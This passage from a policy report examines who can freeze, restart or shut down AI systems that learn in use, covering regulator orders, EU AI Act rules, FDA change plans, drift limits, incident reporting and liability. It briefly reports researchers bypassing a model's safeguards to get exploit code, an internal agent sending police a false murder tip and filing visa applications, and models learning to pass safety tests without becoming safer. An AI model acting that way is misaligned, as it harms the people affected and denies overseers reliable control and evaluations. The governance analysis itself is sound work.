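The number of mistakes grows too. If each of the 20 employees orders a needless stop once in 1,000 days, the group will order about seven a year. Seven needless freezes at $5,000 each cost about $35,000, far less than one fault that does $1.8 million of harm, but seven needless shutdowns at $200,000 each cost $1.4 million. On these figures, the company should let all 20 freeze the learning and perhaps three or four shut down the service. The incident commander on duty should be one of them, so that somebody can always shut it down immediately.

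The people allowed to restart the system should not all come from the team that loses money while it is off. A safety reviewer alone would also be a poor choice, because a reviewer takes the blame for a second failure and gets little credit for a prompt return. Requiring signatures from both the team and a safety reviewer counters both biases, but it can produce a stalemate that keeps the service off for weeks.

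To avoid this, the company can treat the service and the learning separately. Once an earlier checkpoint passes its tests, with any suspect memories removed, either signatory could use it to restore the chatbot for users with learning switched off. Both signatures would be needed only to restart learning. A long disagreement would then mean missing a few weeks of improvements, which is a small loss at Composer's rate of improvement.

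## When do regulators, courts and governments decide?

An outside authority may be able to stop a harmful system if nobody inside the company does. In April 2024 TikTok suspended a rewards scheme two days after the European Commission opened a case about it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models on the day the US government restricted them. Neither case involved a fault that the product had learned from its users. The European Union has written rules for systems that learn in use, but most of these rules don't take effect until December 2027.

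### How fast authorities have acted

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped two chatbots in early 2023. On February 2, it issued an order with immediate effect against the companion app Replika, which had been available for more than five years. The Garante cited unsuitable replies to minors and the lack of a real age check. It fined the company behind the app €5 million in April 2025, more than two years after the order.

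The ChatGPT order followed a visible failure. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak, the lack of an age check and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI added an age check, clearer notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. An objection keeps data out of future training but doesn't remove anything a model has already learned.

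TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of TikTok, launched in France and Spain in April 2024. It included a scheme that paid users in vouchers for watching videos and inviting friends. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it. On April 17 the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment. On April 22 the Commission opened a case and announced that it intended to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily on April 24, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently.

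The Garante could point to a missing age check, and the Commission to a missing document. No authority in these cases first had to measure how many people the product had harmed. The Commission was much slower when the dispute was about the effects of a design. It opened a case about TikTok's main app in February 2024, and that case was still running long after the TikTok Lite case had closed.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

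Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

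On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

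The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the government acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of any serious way around those safeguards.

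The government based the order on access to a capable model, so it is no precedent for judging a fault that a system has learned. It does show how fast a government can act against a model that runs on its maker's own service, and how a restriction can turn into a full shutdown. If an authority ordered a company to stop learning from children's conversations, and the company couldn't tell which conversations those were, it would have to freeze all learning. An operator that can separate its users, functions and forms of learning has a better chance of obeying a narrow order without shutting off more than the order covers.

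If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was close to a false alarm. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government could not have known it on June 12, three days after the release. The government's failure to give detailed written reasons weakens its case, because outsiders could not judge whether the evidence justified the order or what would be enough to lift it.

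### What the EU requires of systems that learn

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Having many users does not make a general chatbot high-risk.

The Act's rule on feedback loops, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool favours men, the company hires more men, and the tool then learns from those men's records what a good employee looks like. Each round of learning would strengthen the bias, even though nobody had attacked the tool or changed its design.

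Several other articles set out who must stop a system or report on it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many of the starting dates.

| Article | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it safely, with a stop button or similar | Not yet in force |
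| 15 | Developers must limit feedback loops | Not yet in force |
| 20 | A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | Not yet in force |
| 43 | A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment | In force, but the requirements it checks are not |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | In force, but the high-risk classification is not |
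| 79 | National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most | In force |
| 93 | The Commission can ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | In force |

The postponed duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for safety components in products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act. That chapter includes the article defining which systems are high-risk, so the incident rule is in force but applies to little yet.

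The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. It is unclear how the design-change rule applies to live learning. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027, let it learn for two years and argue that its design had never changed, because only the weights were different.

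Since December 2, 2026, providers may not put AI systems on the EU market that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, including correcting misuse that users report.

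If the Digital Omnibus ban had applied in January 2026, European authorities would have had a direct ground for acting over Grok's sexual images of children. The ban would have covered fewer of the pictures of women, because it excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, and many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis.

The same law moved the power over many of the best-known systems to the AI Office, a body inside the Commission. The office now has exclusive authority under the Act over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep data, withdraw a system from the market, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

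A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these systems must ask the AI Office to look into it. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, though it can act sooner and on its own initiative. A live-learning model could go through hundreds of versions in four months. The AI Act also leaves data protection law in place, so the Garante could still issue an order like the one against ChatGPT if the fault involved personal data.

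### Changes agreed in advance

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a substantial modification normally makes a high-risk system legally new, and the provider has to have it assessed again. But changes the system learns don't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined them in advance and assessed them at the start, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

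This gives providers a reason to describe those limits broadly, because a narrow description means another assessment whenever the system learns something unexpected. But accepting a very broad one would mean approving almost anything the system might become. CERRE asks regulators for examples of changes that do and don't count, and for numerical thresholds where feasible.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of the same idea. Since December 2022 it has had explicit legal authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's guidance asks for a plan in three parts:

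1. A description of the planned changes. They should be specific enough to test, and they should keep the device within its intended use.
2. A protocol for making each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results a new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will release the update and tell users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

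Consider an invented device that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the manufacturer can show with 95% confidence that the new version still catches at least 90% of strokes. In a test on 300 scans with confirmed strokes, a new version catches 282, or 94%. The lower end of the usual confidence interval is

$$0.94 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{300}} \approx 0.913,$$

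so the version passes. If it had caught 94 of 100 strokes, the lower end would have been about 89.3% and it would have failed, despite having the same score. The manufacturer would then keep the old version in service until it had better evidence.

Under an arrangement like this, before any failure occurs, the regulator and the manufacturer have agreed on what may change, which measurement counts and what happens if a version falls short. The manufacturer can also act quickly, because the slow public review took place before the first update.

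But the FDA's method fits a device that changes a few times a year much better than one that changes several times a day. At one update every five hours, the stroke device would need 34 tests a week. If each test used fresh scans, the manufacturer would have to find more than 10,000 confirmed strokes every week. A version just short of the 90% limit would also pass about one test in 40 by luck, so over 34 tests of such versions, the chance of at least one passing would be about 58%. Reusing the same scans would save money, but the manufacturer might gradually select versions that suited those scans better than new patients.

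A plan for one system can also leave out its effects on others. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the rating to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer patients under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But its ratings now mean something slightly different, and nobody has tested the other two systems with them. The ward alarm could get worse even though its maker changed nothing and everybody followed their plans.

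### Drift limits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators had tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger another evaluation, so the rule would not depend on listing every change in advance. The Initiative lists drift bounds among several possible responses, none of which it considers fully developed.

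The hardest part is choosing how to measure the model's change since release. The change in its weights is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to danger, because a small change might weaken refusals while a much larger one might only improve the model's French. Test scores are a better guide, but they can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests at release and still refuses 900 a month later, but it now answers 50 that it used to refuse and refuses 50 that it used to answer. Its score is the same, but its behaviour has changed on 10% of the requests, and a regulator would want to know which 50 it now answers.

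A coding model that gets better at its job drifts further from the tested version every day, so a limit on all change would keep stopping it for no good reason. The limits should apply to changes that increase risk, such as a fall in refusals or a rise in dangerous skills. Testing refusals alone might miss the problem in one of the Oxford initiative's scenarios, where a coding assistant becomes better at exploiting software flaws because it learns from honest security researchers.

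The limit should be measured from the original version, because a limit measured from the previous version would miss a slow decline like the one in the SafeAnchor experiment.

A rule that only requires retesting leaves the system running and learning while someone arranges the test. The law could instead require a freeze as soon as the system passes the limit, which would give evaluators a single version to examine. If the system had already become dangerous, the operator would also have to restore an earlier checkpoint or shut it down.

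Repeated testing may change a system that learns. The Oxford initiative warns that the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy and keeping its conversations out of the training data, though the model could still learn about the tests from users who discuss them.

### When companies must report

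An authority can rarely stop a failure it hasn't heard about. Laws on both sides of the Atlantic set deadlines for telling it:

| Law | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days after a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally, with almost nothing to apply to |
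| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | No, from January 1, 2027 |

The definitions leave out many of the failures in the earlier cases. According to the text on the AI Act Explorer website, the EU defines a serious incident as death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 applies only to the most powerful models, and covers events such as injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably not have qualified when OpenAI withdrew it, because nobody had yet linked a particular injury to it.

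Under the EU rule, a provider must tell the authorities about a serious incident before investigating it in any way that alters the system and could affect later work on the cause. A live-learning system alters itself, so its provider would have to save the version involved straight away, along with its memories and recent training data, or the evidence could be gone within hours. Stopping the harm still has to come first, but an operator that keeps checkpoints can do that and preserve the evidence.

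These deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that the company did not tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only recently found the events in its logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any known similar incidents immediately. A 72-hour deadline would not have produced an earlier report, but a duty to search the logs every week might have.

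SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about transparency, and neither gives the state a general power to switch a model off. Three proposals in Congress would give a federal regulator something closer to one, but none had become law by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, compares them. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block a dangerous model. Beyond that, they differ:

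- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make a company obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not impose binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

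Approval before release makes sense for models released every few months. If every update counted as a release, a product updated every five hours would need about 1,750 approvals a year. If updates didn't count, the approved version would be replaced on the first day. The likely solution is for regulators to approve the learning process and its limits, as the FDA does, and to use the evaluators inside the company to check that the process stays within those limits.

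### Who is liable when users change the model?

Courts usually deal with a failure after it has happened, by deciding who pays. Live learning makes that harder, as *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) shows with a hypothetical case. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the product for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

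Each of them could arguably be held responsible. The agent caused the change, but probably couldn't have recognised it. The software company chose to adapt a general tool to a business with known risks of discrimination. The developer knows the most about testing models, but no longer controls what this one learns. Wilf-Townsend argues that today's laboratories make good targets for regulation because they have both expertise and control, and that live learning could leave these with different parties.

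CERRE explains that under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. This rule could cover the software company, which deliberately retrained the model, but it fits the agent badly because the agent only used the product as intended.

A sensible starting point is to hold whoever runs the learning loop responsible, because they can log and test the changes and switch the learning off. If the software company collects the agent's feedback and updates the model, it should be responsible for the result. A user who deliberately teaches a model to break the law should share responsibility.

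Strict liability would go further. Kahn defines it as responsibility for harm regardless of negligence or intention, such as a tiger's owner has in many jurisdictions. In the earlier example, the company bore only a tenth of the harm and had a shutdown threshold of 53%. The threshold would fall to about 18% if the company had to pay for half of the harm, and to 10%, the right figure for everyone together, if it had to pay for all of it. But victims can sue only if they know what happened to them, and the insurance clients might never learn that a model had treated them differently.

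Courts can also act before a trial. A US federal judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the hardships compare and what the public interest requires. This test resembles the stopping rule, which uses the probability of harm and the losses from shutting the system off or leaving it running. But somebody first has to bring the case and gather the evidence, most of which the company holds.

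### Legitimacy and speed

A public authority can represent people whom a company has little reason to consider. The women whose photographs Grok altered weren't necessarily X's customers, and they had no say in whether the feature stayed on. A regulator can also impose the same limit on every competitor, so no company loses business by stopping first.

A government's main weakness in making this decision is that it knows less than the operator. The US government acted against Fable after one report from another company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests letting regulators see how a model behaves in real time. This would help, but Wilf-Townsend points out that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could seriously invade their privacy. Aggregate figures, such as refusal rates and how much the models differ from the tested version, would reveal much less about any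 one person.

Fair procedure takes time too. Before the AI Office can formally find that a company has broken the rules, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and let the company see the case file. The EU's courts can review the decision. These safeguards make it harder for officials to shut down a system for political reasons, as may have happened to BabyQ in China, but they also make the process too slow for a fault that spreads in hours.

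Temporary orders can combine the two. A regulator could order an immediate freeze when a company passes an agreed drift limit or can't produce its learning logs, as the Commission moved against TikTok Lite over a missing assessment. The regulator would give its reasons in writing, and the order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the regulator produced evidence of harm. If the freeze was a mistake, users would lose two weeks of improvements. A full shutdown would need stronger evidence from the start, unless the possible harm was grave and permanent.
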